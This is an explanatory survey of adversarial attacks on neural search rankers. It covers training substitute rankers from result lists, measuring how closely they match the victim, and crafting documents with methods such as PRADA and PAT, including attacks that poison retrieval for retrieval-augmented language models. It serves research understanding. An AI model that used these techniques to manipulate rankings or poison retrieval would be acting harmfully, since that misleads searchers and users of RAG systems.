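# Attacking search rankers through substitute models trained on their results

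## What can an attacker learn from a search engine's results?

In a substitute-model attack on search, an attacker tries to push a document up the rankings by testing changes to it on a copy of the ranking model. Search companies keep their models secret, but anyone can enter a query and record the order of the results. With enough of these lists, an attacker can train a second model, the substitute ranker, to produce similar orderings. The attacker can examine the substitute's inner workings and rewrite a document until the substitute ranks it near the top. The attacker hopes the rewritten document will also rise in the victim ranker, the secret model under attack. If it does, researchers say the attack transfers.

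*PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats the attack as a new kind of web spam, alongside term spam, which tailors a page's text to certain queries, and link spam, which builds links to make a page look important.

### From a query to a page of results

Search systems usually work in two stages, because running the most accurate ranking model on every document for every query would take far too long. First-stage retrieval is a fast search that cuts millions of documents down to a list of candidates. A slower model then ranks them.

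The classic first-stage method is BM25, a formula that scores a document by the query words it contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. BM25 does not account for word order or synonyms.

Newer rankers build on transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, of which BERT is the best-known example in search. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) sorts these rankers into two groups. The first group reorders candidates that an earlier stage has found, usually with a cross-encoder, which processes the query and one document together and outputs a relevance score. A cross-encoder must run once for every query-document pair, so it is too slow for more than a short list. The second group, dense retrievers, turns documents and queries into vectors separately and returns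 the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Dense retrievers can search a whole collection because they compute the document vectors before the query arrives.

In an example with invented ranks, BM25 retrieves 1,000 passages out of several million for the query "how long does an egg take to boil". An advertisement for egg boilers that repeats the query words comes third, and a recipe with the actual answer comes fortieth. The cross-encoder then scores all 1,000 query-passage pairs, moves the recipe to first place and drops the advertisement to two-hundredth. The collection also contains a passage that reads "seven minutes in simmering water gives a soft yolk". It shares no word with the query, so BM25 doesn't retrieve it and the cross-encoder never scores it. A dense retriever might have found it.

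The second stage greatly changes what people see. *Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) compared rankers on a standard set of Bing questions by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query full marks if the first relevant passage is at the top, half marks if it is second, and so on down to tenth place. BM25 alone scored 18.7 out of 100, and the small cross-encoder MiniLM scored 39.7. An attacker who wants to reach the first page therefore has good reason to target the reordering model.

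### Levels of access

The difficulty of the attack depends on what the attacker can see. Wu and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With full ("white-box") access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each word would move the score. At the second level, the attacker sees the model's relevance scores but not its parameters. With rank-only access, the attacker sees only the order of the results, and usually only the top of the list.

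Wu and colleagues call rank-only access the realistic assumption for web search, since most real engines are closed and reveal only their final ranking. A results page shows links in order, without scores.

The order of results still gives an attacker a good deal of information. Ten results yield 45 comparisons such as "for this query, this document beats that one", and a hundred yield 4,950. With a hundred results per query, a few thousand queries give the attacker millions of comparisons without any human labelling. However, the list does not show whether third place beat fourth narrowly or by a wide margin. If a document is missing, the attacker cannot tell whether the cross-encoder scored it low or the first stage never retrieved it.

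An attacker with rank-only access can also change a document and check where the victim now ranks it. PRADA, an attack by Wu and colleagues, does this after every word it swaps and keeps the swap only if the rank improves. Such a live rank check uses no scores or gradients, so the setting still counts as rank-only. But it requires much more of the attacker than collecting lists, because the victim has to rank each new version of the document. A success rate obtained with live rank checks is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack works through transfer alone.

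### The attack as a chain

In an attack that relies on transfer alone, the attacker observes result lists, trains a substitute model on them, uses the substitute to write an adversarial document, publishes it, and waits to see whether the victim ranker places it higher.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a passage rose in the rankings without becoming more useful to the searcher. The query was about the type of eruption of a particular volcano. The target document, the passage they wanted to promote, was about the costs of the French and Indian War and mentioned the war's "eruption into a worldwide conflict". MiniLM, the victim model, ranked it 998th. The researchers used their substitute model to generate a few words and put them at the front of the passage, which then ranked 65th. When they dropped the requirement that the added words read fluently, it ranked 6th.

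In an experiment like this, the fourth link takes no effort because the researchers give the changed text directly to the victim ranker. On the open web, an engine would first have to crawl the page, let it through its spam filters and retrieve it as a candidate.

### Where the idea came from

The method came to search from image classification. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, using only the labels it returned. They submitted a small set of images to the classifier (for handwritten digits, ten of each were enough) and trained a substitute on the labels. They then used the substitute's derivatives to find the directions in which its output was changing, made new images along those directions, obtained labels for these from the classifier, and trained the substitute again. MetaMind's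 model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial images they made with the finished substitute. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. The platforms had trained all of these models for the researchers' own accounts, so the attacks were tested on real hosted models but not on products that the public relied on.

The substitute can be a different kind of model from the victim. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, could each serve as a substitute for every type of classifier studied except decision trees.

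Wallace, Stern and Song applied the idea to language and to systems in public use in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020). They sent sentences to the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran and trained imitation models on the translations. For English to German, they used about 4.5 million sentences and estimated that the data could cost as little as $10. The copies scored within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, the usual 100-point measure of translation quality. Attacks that worked on a copy also worked on the original 11% to 23% of the time.

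This is far below the figures for images, but the tasks differ. Papernot and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, whereas one of the two translation attacks had to turn a chosen word into its opposite, and the other had to turn the input into nonsense while keeping its malicious translation.

Wallace and colleagues also tested how much imitation contributed to their attacks. It helped a lot, but some attacks transferred without it. When they attacked an ordinary translation model trained on public data, 8.8% of the attacks transferred to Google, about half the rate from their imitation model. In a laboratory test, 38% of attacks transferred from an imitation model to its victim, compared with 11.5% between two models trained on separate halves of the same data.

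Ranking needed one more adjustment because a document rises only by overtaking others, whereas a classifier judges each input by itself. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) made this adjustment for image search, where a typical attacker is a seller who wants a product photo to come up first. If $d(q,c)$ is the distance between query $q$ and the seller's image $c$, the seller needs $d(q,c) < d(q,x)$ for every competing image $x$. The attack changes the image too slightly for people to notice, in a way that reduces the total amount by which these inequalities fail. In 2022, Wu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues applied the approach to text ranking, using substitute models trained on result lists.

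Learning from a competitor's search results has also been alleged outside research. Wallace and colleagues cite a 2011 post in which Google accused Microsoft's Bing of using Google's results, which Microsoft denied.

### Why an attack on one model should work on another

The usual explanation is that models trained on similar data come to rely on similar cues, including cues that no person would use. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) formalized this idea for image classifiers. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an input $x$ into a number. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, the feature is useful if it is positively correlated with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] > 0$. It is robust if that stays true after an adversary makes the worst small change $\delta$ to each input, $\mathbb{E}[\inf_\delta y \cdot f(x+\delta)] > 0$.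 Ordinary training rewards a model for using features that are useful but not robust, because they help predict the label, even though a tiny change to the input can reverse that correlation.

To show that such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to a wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new dataset looked entirely mislabelled. Yet a new model trained on it correctly classified 43.7% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset on which guessing would get 10%. They then trained five network designs on this kind of data. The designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the original classifier's adversarial images, as one would expect if these images transfer because models share brittle features.

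This applies to search only by analogy, but the analogy is plausible. *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?* (2022) cites earlier studies in which exact word matches and the importance of individual terms influenced BERT rankers. Two rankers trained on similar queries and passages have probably both learned such cues, so a document that exploits them in one should also rank higher in the other.

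The explanation has limits. Ilyas and colleagues themselves point to adversarial images that do not depend on such features, which another researcher designed not to transfer between models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that adversarial images hardly transfer between models trained in different ways, such as supervised classification, where every image has a label, and contrastive learning, where the model learns which images belong together. If the same holds for text, training on similar data will not be enough for attacks to transfer, and attacks developed on a copy of a cross-encoder may work poorly against a dense retriever. Researchers also disagree about what the models share. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) lists similar features, similar weights and similar decision boundaries as competing explanations, and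 cites evidence that models trained on the large ImageNet collection do not have similar weights.

### How researchers score an attack

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial documents that rank at least one place higher than the originals did. Average boost is the mean number of places gained. The top-10 rate is the share of adversarial documents that reach the first ten results. It comes closest to what an attacker wants, since few people look at results far down the list.

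The three can disagree completely. In the invented cases below, each attack targets ten documents, one for each of ten queries.

| Attack | What happens | Success rate | Average boost | Top-10 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All ten move from rank 998 to 700 | 100% | 298 | 0% |
| B | Two move from 998 to 5, eight stay put | 20% | 198.6 | 20% |
| C | All ten move from 15 to 9 | 100% | 6 | 100% |

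Attack A ties for the best success rate and gives the largest boost, but it is worthless to the attacker because the document still ends up at rank 700, where nobody will see it.

Published results show the same split between success rate and size of boost. In one of the transfer tests by Liu and colleagues, HotFlip, an older method that swaps words one at a time, succeeded 88.4% of the time, but its average boost was 39 places and none of its passages reached the top 100. The researchers' own method, PAT, succeeded only 47.2% of the time in that test, but its average boost was 316 places and 19.4% of its passages reached the top 100. Of the PAT passages, 7% reached the top 20, the narrowest band reported.

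### MS MARCO and the usual experiment

Much of this research uses *MS MARCO* (2016), a collection of 1,010,916 questions from Bing's search logs and 8,841,823 passages from web documents that Bing retrieved. Because the questions are real, it represents web search better than most test sets do. Wu and colleagues found that the passages average 58 words, so the six-word insertions that Liu and colleagues use as their standard make up about a tenth of the altered passage.

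In the usual set-up, the target document is already among the candidates. Liu and colleagues took lists of 1,000 passages and tried to promote the five that the victim had ranked lowest. Wu and colleagues took lists of 100 and picked nine targets for each query, one from every band of ten between rank 11 and rank 100. Their documents can gain at most 99 places, against 999 for Liu and colleagues, so average boosts from the two designs are not comparable. Neither design tests whether an attacker can get a page through the first stage, because a page that BM25 would not have retrieved for the query is never a target, however highly the cross-encoder might have ranked it.

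If shared data explains transfer, the experimental set-up can also make transfer easier. Wu and colleagues trained their victim model from BERT on MS MARCO queries. Their substitute also started from the original BERT, and they trained it on the victim's result lists for other MS MARCO queries. An attacker facing a commercial engine would know neither the starting model nor the training data.

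## How is a substitute ranker trained from search results, and how closely does it match?

Rankers normally learn from human judgements. For MS MARCO, people marked the passages that answered each question, and a model learns to score those passages above the rest. An attacker who wants to copy a particular ranker instead needs examples of how that ranker scores passages, but has only its result lists.

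Engineers often copy one model into another through distillation. With full access to both, they train a small "student" model to reproduce the scores of a large "teacher", or the gaps between those scores. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual distillation losses need those scores, so they don't work under rank-only access. Liu's and Wu's teams both used pseudo-relevance feedback instead, an old idea in search, which is to treat the top results in a list as if a person had marked them relevant and learn from them.

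### Treating the first result as the right answer

To train the substitute for PRADA, Wu and colleagues send a set of queries to the victim and record the order in which it ranks 100 candidates for each. They label the top $k$ results relevant and all the others irrelevant. Then they train a BERT ranker to score the first group above the second, using a hinge loss:

$$L_s = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \max\bigl(0,\; m - [\,f_s(q, T_q) - f_s(q, R_q)\,]\bigr)$$

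Here $Q$ is the set of queries and $f_s$ is the substitute's score. For each query $q$, $T_q$ is the top $k$ results on the victim's list and $R_q$ is the rest. The margin $m$, usually 1, is how much higher a relevant document should score than an irrelevant one. The formula gives each group of documents a single score, but it is easiest to read as comparing one document from each group.

Suppose the substitute gives the victim's top result a score of 3.2 and a lower result a score of 1.5. The lead is 1.7, which exceeds the margin of 1, so the loss is zero and the pair doesn't change the model. If the lower result scores 2.8, the lead is only 0.4 and the loss is 0.6. Training then adjusts the model to raise the first score and lower the second.

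Wu and colleagues set $k$ to 1 because most MS MARCO queries have only one document that people marked as relevant. This makes the substitute's task much like the victim's own training task, but it ignores most of the list's ordering. Of the 4,950 comparisons in a list of 100, only the 99 that involve the first result enter the loss. A substitute that scored the victim's top result well above the rest would have a loss of zero even if it ranked the other 99 documents in reverse order.

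### Learning from pairs

Liu and colleagues use more of the victim's ranking. Each training example combines a query, a passage from the victim's list, and another passage that the victim ranked lower. They don't have to decide which results count as relevant, because the third and seventh results make as valid an example as the first and twentieth.

Their substitute, Pairwise BERT, is a cross-encoder. It reads the query with the first passage, then the query with the second, and produces two numbers each time. If $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the two pairs of numbers, the loss is

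$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,y \cdot \log\bigl(\operatorname{softmax}(s_i - s_j)\bigr)$$

where $y$ records which passage the victim ranked higher, and the softmax function turns two numbers into probabilities that add up to one. With only two numbers, the expression simplifies. Let $g$ be the second number minus the first for a given passage. The probability that the model assigns to passage $i$ ranking above passage $j$ is then

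$$P(i \text{ above } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(g_i - g_j)}}$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the victim's actual order. If the passage that the victim preferred leads by 2, the model gives the correct order a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. If that passage trails by 2, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Unlike the hinge loss, this loss never quite reaches zero, so even pairs that the model already orders correctly keep pushing the scores slightly apart.

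Liu and colleagues also feed each pair to the model in reverse, with the opposite label, so that both labels are equally common. In the simplified formula, the reversed pair has the same loss as the original, so it adds no information about the victim.

A list of 1,000 passages contains 499,500 pairs, far too many to use for every query, and most of them would be easy. Liu and colleagues therefore concentrate on the top of the list. In their final design, they take the victim's first 25 passages and four others chosen at random from the rest. The top 25 form $25 \times 24 / 2 = 300$ pairs with one another and $25 \times 4 = 100$ pairs with the other four, for a total of 400 per query. They collected lists for the 6,980 queries in MS MARCO's development set, which should give about 2.8 million pairs, though they report approximately 2.7 million.

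Training at this scale doesn't require a large company's resources. All the experiments ran on one server with eight graphics processors, with each query and passage shortened to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

### Copying a dense retriever from ten results

PRADA and Pairwise BERT both produce a cross-encoder. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a substitute dense retriever to attack retrieval-augmented generation systems, in which a language model answers questions using documents that a search system finds. These systems usually pass only a handful of documents to the language model, so *SentAttack* assumes that the attacker sees ten results per query.

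Ten results give the attacker good examples of documents the retriever ranks high but few of those it ranks low. Documents on unrelated subjects are easy to find but add little to the training, since almost any retriever can tell them from the right ones. Wei and colleagues get better examples by entering each of the ten documents as a new query. This returns up to 100 more documents, in ten lists that will often overlap.

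For the query "how long does an egg take to boil", the first ten results might include a recipe for soft-boiled eggs. When the attacker enters the whole recipe as a query, the system might return pages on poached eggs and kitchen timers. These pages are on related subjects but weren't among the first ten results, so the victim must have ranked them lower. Wei and colleagues call these pages hard negatives, and they also add random negatives, such as a page on mortgage rates, from the results for other queries.

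The substitute consists of a query encoder and a document encoder, both built on BERT. If $e_q$ and $e_d$ are the vectors they produce, the similarity of query and document is

$$s(q,d) = \exp(e_q^{\top} e_d / \tau)$$

where $\tau$ is a setting that controls how sharply the score separates near matches from distant ones. For a set of documents, the similarities are added up. For each query, let $S^+$ be the total for the documents from the first ten, $S^h$ the total for the hard negatives and $S^r$ the total for the random ones. The loss is the average, over all queries, of

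$$-\ln \frac{S^+}{S^+ + S^h + S^r}$$

The fraction is the share of the total similarity that goes to documents the victim returned. If the three sets have similarities of 6, 3 and 1, the share is 60% and the loss is 0.51. If training moves the vectors so that the similarities become 9, 0.9 and 0.1, the share rises to 90% and the loss falls to 0.11. As with PRADA, training ignores part of the victim's ranking order. The loss would be the same if the victim had returned its ten documents in reverse.

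The method also multiplies the number of queries by eleven, and ten of every eleven are entire documents, which few people would enter as a query.

This training, which pulls some vectors together and pushes others apart, is called contrastive learning. MCARA, a 2023 attack on dense retrievers that Wei and colleagues use as a comparison, also uses contrastive learning, but to write the adversarial document, working with several vector representations of the target. Wei and colleagues fault earlier attacks, including MCARA, for assuming that an attacker can see as many as 1,000 candidates for a query.

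### Two measures of agreement

An attacker can check a substitute by sending new queries to both it and the victim ranker and comparing their result lists, which requires no human labels. Liu and colleagues compared the lists in two ways.

Top-10 overlap is the share of the victim's first ten results that also appear in the substitute's first ten, averaged over queries. If the two lists share seven results for a query, in any order, the overlap for that query is 70%.

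Rank-biased overlap takes account of order. It computes the overlap of the first result alone, then of the first two, the first three and so on, and averages these figures with weights that shrink by a constant factor $p$ at each step. If $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the first $d$ results on the two lists, the standard definition is

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

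Liu and colleagues computed rank-biased overlap down to rank 1,000, but with $p$ set to 0.7 it describes little beyond the first page. The first result alone has 30% of the weight, and the first ten depths together have 97%. Swapping the first two results in one of two identical lists lowers rank-biased overlap to 70% but leaves top-10 overlap at 100%. Swapping the tenth and eleventh results instead lowers top-10 overlap to 90%, while rank-biased overlap stays at 99.9%.

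### How well the copies matched

Liu and colleagues trained a substitute on MiniLM's lists that had a top-10 overlap of 77.0% with MiniLM and a rank-biased overlap of 66.1%. Their substitute for BERT-Large, a bigger and older ranker, matched it less closely, at 71.3% and 63.0%. They tested both on 43 queries from the 2019 TREC Deep Learning Track evaluation. The top tens for those queries have 430 places in total, so one percentage point of top-10 overlap is about four passages.

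Two good rankers will agree on many results even if neither has copied the other, because some passages plainly answer the question. Liu and colleagues checked for this by comparing each substitute with the other substitute's victim. The substitute for BERT-Large had an overlap of 68.4% with MiniLM, while MiniLM's own substitute had 77%, so copying the right victim raised agreement by 8.6 points. For BERT-Large the gain was only 2.7 points, since the substitute for MiniLM already had an overlap of 68.6% with it. That gain amounts to about a dozen passages across all 43 queries and could easily be chance.

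A substitute's match to its victim can also be judged against how closely two training runs of the same ranker agree. Two runs that differ only in the random seed, which fixes such things as the order of the examples, produce slightly different rankers. Liu and colleagues report that two such runs of Pairwise BERT had a top-10 overlap of 75.3% and a rank-biased overlap of 64.4%. The copy of MiniLM matches its victim slightly better than these two runs match each other, so by this standard it is about as good as anyone could expect.

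Their paper describes the same figures in two ways. In describing the experiment, they say they compared this Pairwise BERT model with BERT-Large, not with a second run of itself. If so, the figures don't measure how much two runs agree, and they weaken the case for copying. The Pairwise BERT model was trained on public MS MARCO labels, without BERT-Large's results, yet its overlap with BERT-Large's top ten would be 75.3%, compared with 72.1% for the best copy trained on BERT-Large's lists. On rank-biased overlap, the best copy would still be slightly ahead, with 65.2% against 64.4%.

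Liu and colleagues also tested a copy under ideal conditions. They used one Pairwise BERT model as the victim and trained another of the same design on the same triples, labelled by the victim. Top-10 overlap was 77.7%, only slightly higher than for MiniLM, but rank-biased overlap rose to 84.7%. The two models' top ten passages still differed, but the first few matched far more often. A real attacker could hardly count on such a close match, so this result is better read as an upper limit.

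For dense retrievers, Wei and colleagues tested their substitute indirectly, by running the same attack once with the substitute and once with the victim. The attack brought 35.2% of a mixed set of target documents into the top ten with the substitute and 38.8% with the victim. The substitute was evidently good enough for this attack, although the attack doesn't depend on it alone. One step adds to the target a whole document that the victim returned during the repeated searches, and that step alone brought 15.8% of a similar mixed set into the top ten.

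### Why a good ranker is not always a good copy

Several researchers judge the substitute by how well it ranks. In the 2023 journal version of PRADA, Wu and colleagues compared the substitute and the victim by mean reciprocal rank. On passages, the substitute scored 33.1 out of 100 and the victim 34.4. On longer documents, the scores were 34.7 and 38.1. They concluded that their training method was enough to mimic the victim's behaviour.

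Similar scores for ranking quality don't show that two rankers return similar results. Suppose one ranker finds the right passage for the first half of a set of queries and fails on the second half, while another does the reverse. Their average scores are the same, but they never succeed on the same query. In Liu and colleagues' results, the copy of MiniLM scored 38.3 on MS MARCO, close to MiniLM's 39.7. But DistilBERT-CAT, a public ranker that other researchers had trained without MiniLM's result lists, scored 38.2, so ranking quality alone would not distinguish it from a copy.

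A substitute can match its target more closely while its search quality falls. Liu and colleagues trained some substitutes on about 400 pairs per query and others on about 1,000. For substitutes with no earlier training as rankers, the larger sample raised top-10 overlap with MiniLM by roughly two to three points, but mean reciprocal rank, a measure of search quality, fell slightly further below MiniLM's.

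Copying is an easy way to build a ranker that performs well. The copy of MiniLM, built on the base version of BERT, scored three points higher than a public ranker of the same size trained on human labels, which scored 35.2. Liu and colleagues suspect that distillation is the reason, since a strong ranker's lists give the substitute many more graded comparisons than one labeled passage per query.

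### What makes a copy worse

How well a substitute performs depends heavily on the queries used to train it. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* with RL-MARA, an attack that learns by trial and error on a substitute which words, phrases and sentences to change. Their victim was RankLLM, a ranker trained to reproduce orderings made by ChatGPT. They trained one substitute on the victim's results for MS MARCO queries, which resemble those the victim had learned from, and another with queries from Natural Questions, a collection of questions from Google's search logs with answers in Wikipedia. The second substitute's mean reciprocal rank was 25.7% lower. If the first is the one they list with a score of 37.9, the second scored about 28.

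The attack was weaker with the second substitute but still worked. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues consider this the more realistic case, since an attacker will rarely have queries like those in the victim's training data. Their figure is for the loss of ranking quality, so it doesn't show how much agreement with RankLLM the substitute lost.

A substitute also does worse if it has to learn to judge relevance and to imitate the victim at the same time. Liu and colleagues trained some substitutes as rankers on public data before training them on the victim's pairs. They trained others on the victim's pairs directly, starting from ordinary BERT, which has learned language but not ranking. Without the earlier ranking training, top-10 overlap with MiniLM was between 71% and 73% for samples of about 400 pairs. Overlap with BERT-Large was 66.1%, compared with 71.3% for a substitute that had that training.

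The prepared copy of MiniLM also did better on unfamiliar material. On a collection of tweets, it scored 45.2 on average precision, a measure of how near the top the relevant results are, while the unprepared copy scored 41.3. Plain BM25 scored 41.4, and MiniLM itself scored 47.5.

The public data for this preparation need not be the victim's own. Liu and colleagues prepared one substitute on a sample of MS MARCO and another on Natural Questions, and their overlaps with MiniLM were then 77.2% and 77.0%. This is consistent with the RL-MARA result because the two tests used Natural Questions differently. Liu and colleagues used it only to teach the substitute ranking in general, and then collected MiniLM's lists for MS MARCO queries. In the RL-MARA test, the attacker sent the Natural Questions queries to the victim, so they determined which of the victim's preferences the substitute could learn.

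The choice of pairs has a smaller effect. The table compares four ways of sampling about 400 pairs per query to train a copy of MiniLM that was first trained on Natural Questions.

| Passages taken from each list | Pairs per query | Top-10 overlap | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 and 19 others | 390 | 76.0% | 60.4% |
| First 20 and 10 others | 390 | 76.0% | 63.0% |
| First 25 and 4 others | 400 | 77.0% | 66.1% |
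| First 29 | 406 | 74.0% | 64.0% |

Pairs from near the top are hard because the victim scored the passages similarly, and the substitute seems to learn most about the order of the first few results from them. But dropping the lower passages altogether didn't help. Increasing the sample to about 1,000 pairs per query lowered rank-biased overlap for all four of these designs. Liu and colleagues speculate that the larger samples contain too many easy pairs, which the model overfits. They chose their final design partly by its results on the same 43 queries, so the 77.0% is probably a little high.

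The MiniLM copies matched their victim better than the BERT-Large copies did, even though BERT-Large is a larger relative of the substitute and MiniLM differs from it in architecture and pretraining data. Liu and colleagues infer that when the attacker doesn't know the training data, the victim's quality affects agreement more than its resemblance to the substitute does. They may be right, but two victims are too few to establish this.

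### Agreement on ordinary and on adversarial documents

All these measurements use ordinary passages, but the attacker wants to know how the victim will rank deliberately altered ones. A substitute that reliably predicts the victim's rankings of ordinary passages can still be misleading about altered ones.

One reason is that the training leaves out so many possible texts. With 29 passages for each of 6,980 queries, the substitute learns from at most about 202,000 different passages, all written for human readers. BERT's vocabulary has roughly 30,000 words and word pieces, so there are about $7 \times 10^{26}$ possible sequences of six. The training does not force the substitute to treat most of these sequences as the victim does.

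The attack also favors documents that the substitute scores higher than the victim does. If both models' scores are on the same scale, the substitute's score for a document is $f_s(d) = f(d) + e(d)$, where $f$ is the victim's score and $e$ is the substitute's error. On ordinary passages the error may be small, say 0.2 either way, and the two models will produce similar rankings. But the attacker picks the document with the highest $f_s$ from an enormous number of candidates, and a large error can raise $f_s$ as much as a high victim score can. Suppose one candidate has $f = 2.5$ and $e = 0.2$, while another has $f = 1$ and $e = 3$. The attacker would pick the second because its substitute score is 4 rather than 2.7, even though the victim would rank the first higher.

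The attack can still work if both models have learned the same brittle cues, because they will then share many mistakes, and a document that exploits those mistakes will rise in both rankings. Top-10 overlap can't show whether the models share these mistakes. Rank-biased overlap at Liu and colleagues' setting can't either, because nearly all of its weight is on the first ten results and their target passages start at the very bottom of the list.

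Their attack results allow a rough comparison. They used each substitute to write additions to low-ranked passages, then tested the altered passages on both victim rankers.

| Substitute trained on | Victim attacked | Top-10 overlap with that victim | Altered passages reaching its top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | MiniLM | 77.0% | 15.2% |
| BERT-Large | MiniLM | 68.4% | 6.0% |
| BERT-Large | BERT-Large | 71.3% | 21.6% |
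| MiniLM | BERT-Large | 68.6% | 19.4% |

For each victim, the substitute that agreed with it more also produced the stronger attack, but the size of the advantage varied a lot. Against MiniLM, the closer substitute had 8.6 points more overlap and got two and a half times as many passages into the top 100. Against BERT-Large, the closer match made little difference. The substitute with the highest agreement in the table produced a weaker attack on its victim than either substitute did on BERT-Large.

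The substitutes' own rankings of the altered passages fit the same pattern. The copy of MiniLM placed 25.8% of the passages written with it in its top 100, but MiniLM itself placed only 15.2% of them in its top 100, so the copy's rankings were considerably too high. The figures for BERT-Large were nearly equal, at 22.0% for the copy and 21.6% for the original, even though this copy had matched its original less closely on ordinary passages than the MiniLM copy had.

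## How does the attacker use the substitute to write documents?

A trained substitute gives the attacker a relevance score for any text and the gradients of that score, both of which the victim ranker keeps hidden. PRADA uses the gradients to choose words, as does PAT, an attack by Liu and colleagues. IDEM, an attack from 2023, uses only the scores, to pick among sentences that a language model has already generated. RL-MARA uses the substitute to train another model to choose which edits to combine.

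### Swapping words along the gradient

Gradients are harder to use on text than on images because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't be changed by a small amount. There is no word 3% of the way from "today" to "currently", for example. However, transformer rankers first turn each token into a vector (768 numbers in the base version of BERT), and those numbers can change smoothly. In a gradient-based attack on text, the attacker shifts these vectors and then has to find real words that match the result.

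PRADA does this with synonyms. Wu and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a loss that the substitute can compute:

$$L_{RA} = \sum_{d' \in L \setminus d} \max\bigl(0,\; \beta - f_s(q, d+p) + f_s(q, d')\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the target document, $p$ is the change made to it, and $f_s$ is the substitute's score for query $q$. The sum runs over every other document $d'$ in the result list $L$. This is the same hinge loss used to train the substitute, with margin $\beta$ (again usually 1), but the attacker now keeps the model fixed and changes the document.

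Suppose the target scores 1.0 and its two competitors score 1.5 and 0.4. The competitors contribute 1.5 and 0.4 to the loss, for a total of 1.9. If new wording raises the target's score to 2.0, the weaker competitor contributes nothing and the stronger one contributes 0.5. The loss reaches zero only when the target leads every competitor by the full margin.

PRADA first uses the gradient to find the words most worth changing. The importance of a token $h$ is

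$$I_h = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L_{RA}}{\partial e_h} \right\rVert_2^2$$

where $e_h$ is the token's vector in the substitute. A high value means that a small shift in the vector would change the loss a lot. PRADA keeps the 50 most important tokens in a document, or the 20 most important in a passage.

PRADA then shifts the vectors of these tokens against the gradient in three steps. This method, projected gradient descent, comes from attacks on images, where a limit on each step keeps the picture looking the same. Wu and colleagues removed the limit because it made their results worse, so PRADA has to preserve the document's meaning through its choice of words. For each important word, it looks up synonyms in a separate set of word vectors, built so that only synonyms lie close together, and tries the one that best matches the shifted vector.

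A live rank check follows each swap, and the old word returns unless the victim now ranks the document higher.

In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, PRADA raised a question-and-answer page about Japan's system of government from 60th place to 35th. It changed "today" to "currently" and "useful" to "helpful", which few readers would notice. It also changed "constitutional monarchy" to "constitution monarchy" and used "he" for the constitution, which more readers might notice. On average, PRADA changed 4.0% of the words across all the documents and 7.8% across the passages, which were much shorter.

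### Building a phrase word by word

PAT leaves the original text alone and adds a short phrase, which Liu and colleagues call a trigger. The attacker first joins the victim's top three results into one text, the anchor. The aim is a trigger $t$ that makes the target passage $p$ beat the anchor $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\min_t \; \mathcal{L}_R(q,\; t \oplus p,\; \mathcal{A})$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means attaching the trigger to the passage. $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the same pairwise loss used to train the substitute, but here the altered passage is the one that should rank higher.

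Trying every six-word phrase would take too long, so PAT builds the trigger from left to right. At each position, a language model scores every word in its vocabulary by how well it would continue the phrase. PAT adds a correction to these scores and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce the pairwise loss. Gradient descent needs an input that changes smoothly, so during this step PAT feeds the substitute a weighted blend of all the words. The weights gradually move towards words that would help the passage rank higher. PAT initially favours words from the anchor and 200 words that the substitute selects for their similarity to the query.

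PAT then returns to real words. It takes the candidates with the most weight and scores each candidate $w$ for position $l$ by

$$s_{pos}(q, t_{1:l-1}; w) + \lambda_1 \log P_g(t_{1:l-1}; w) + \lambda_2\, f_{nsp}(p, t_{1:l-1}; w)$$

where $t_{1:l-1}$ is the phrase so far. The first term is the substitute's relevance score. The second is the log-probability of the phrase under the language model $g$, which measures fluency. The third is a coherence score from BERT, which learned in its original training to predict whether one piece of text follows another. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.1 and $\lambda_2$ to 0.8.

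Suppose, with invented numbers, that one word has a relevance score of 2.0, a log-probability of −8 and a coherence score of 0.3. Its total is $2.0 - 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.44$. A second word has scores of 1.6, −2 and 0.9, for a total of $1.6 - 0.2 + 0.72 = 2.12$. PAT ranks the second word higher, even though the first has a higher relevance score. At each position, PAT keeps the ten best partial phrases and extends them all, which is called beam search.

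The fluency and coherence terms make the attack weaker but the text less suspicious. The share of passages reaching the top 100 of the MiniLM copy rose from 25.8% to 34.2% without the fluency term, to 41.2% without the coherence term, and to 39.6% without either. Human annotators judged 70% of the passages altered by full PAT to be normal, compared with 12% of those altered without the two terms.

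The coherence term also seems to affect where the trigger works best. It measures how well the trigger would follow the passage, although the standard attack puts the trigger first. When Liu and colleagues moved the triggers to the end, the share of passages reaching MiniLM's top 100 fell by nine to eleven percentage points for the versions without the coherence term, but changed by at most two points for those with it.

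PAT chooses every word using the substitute's scores and gradients, and the victim ranks only the finished passage.

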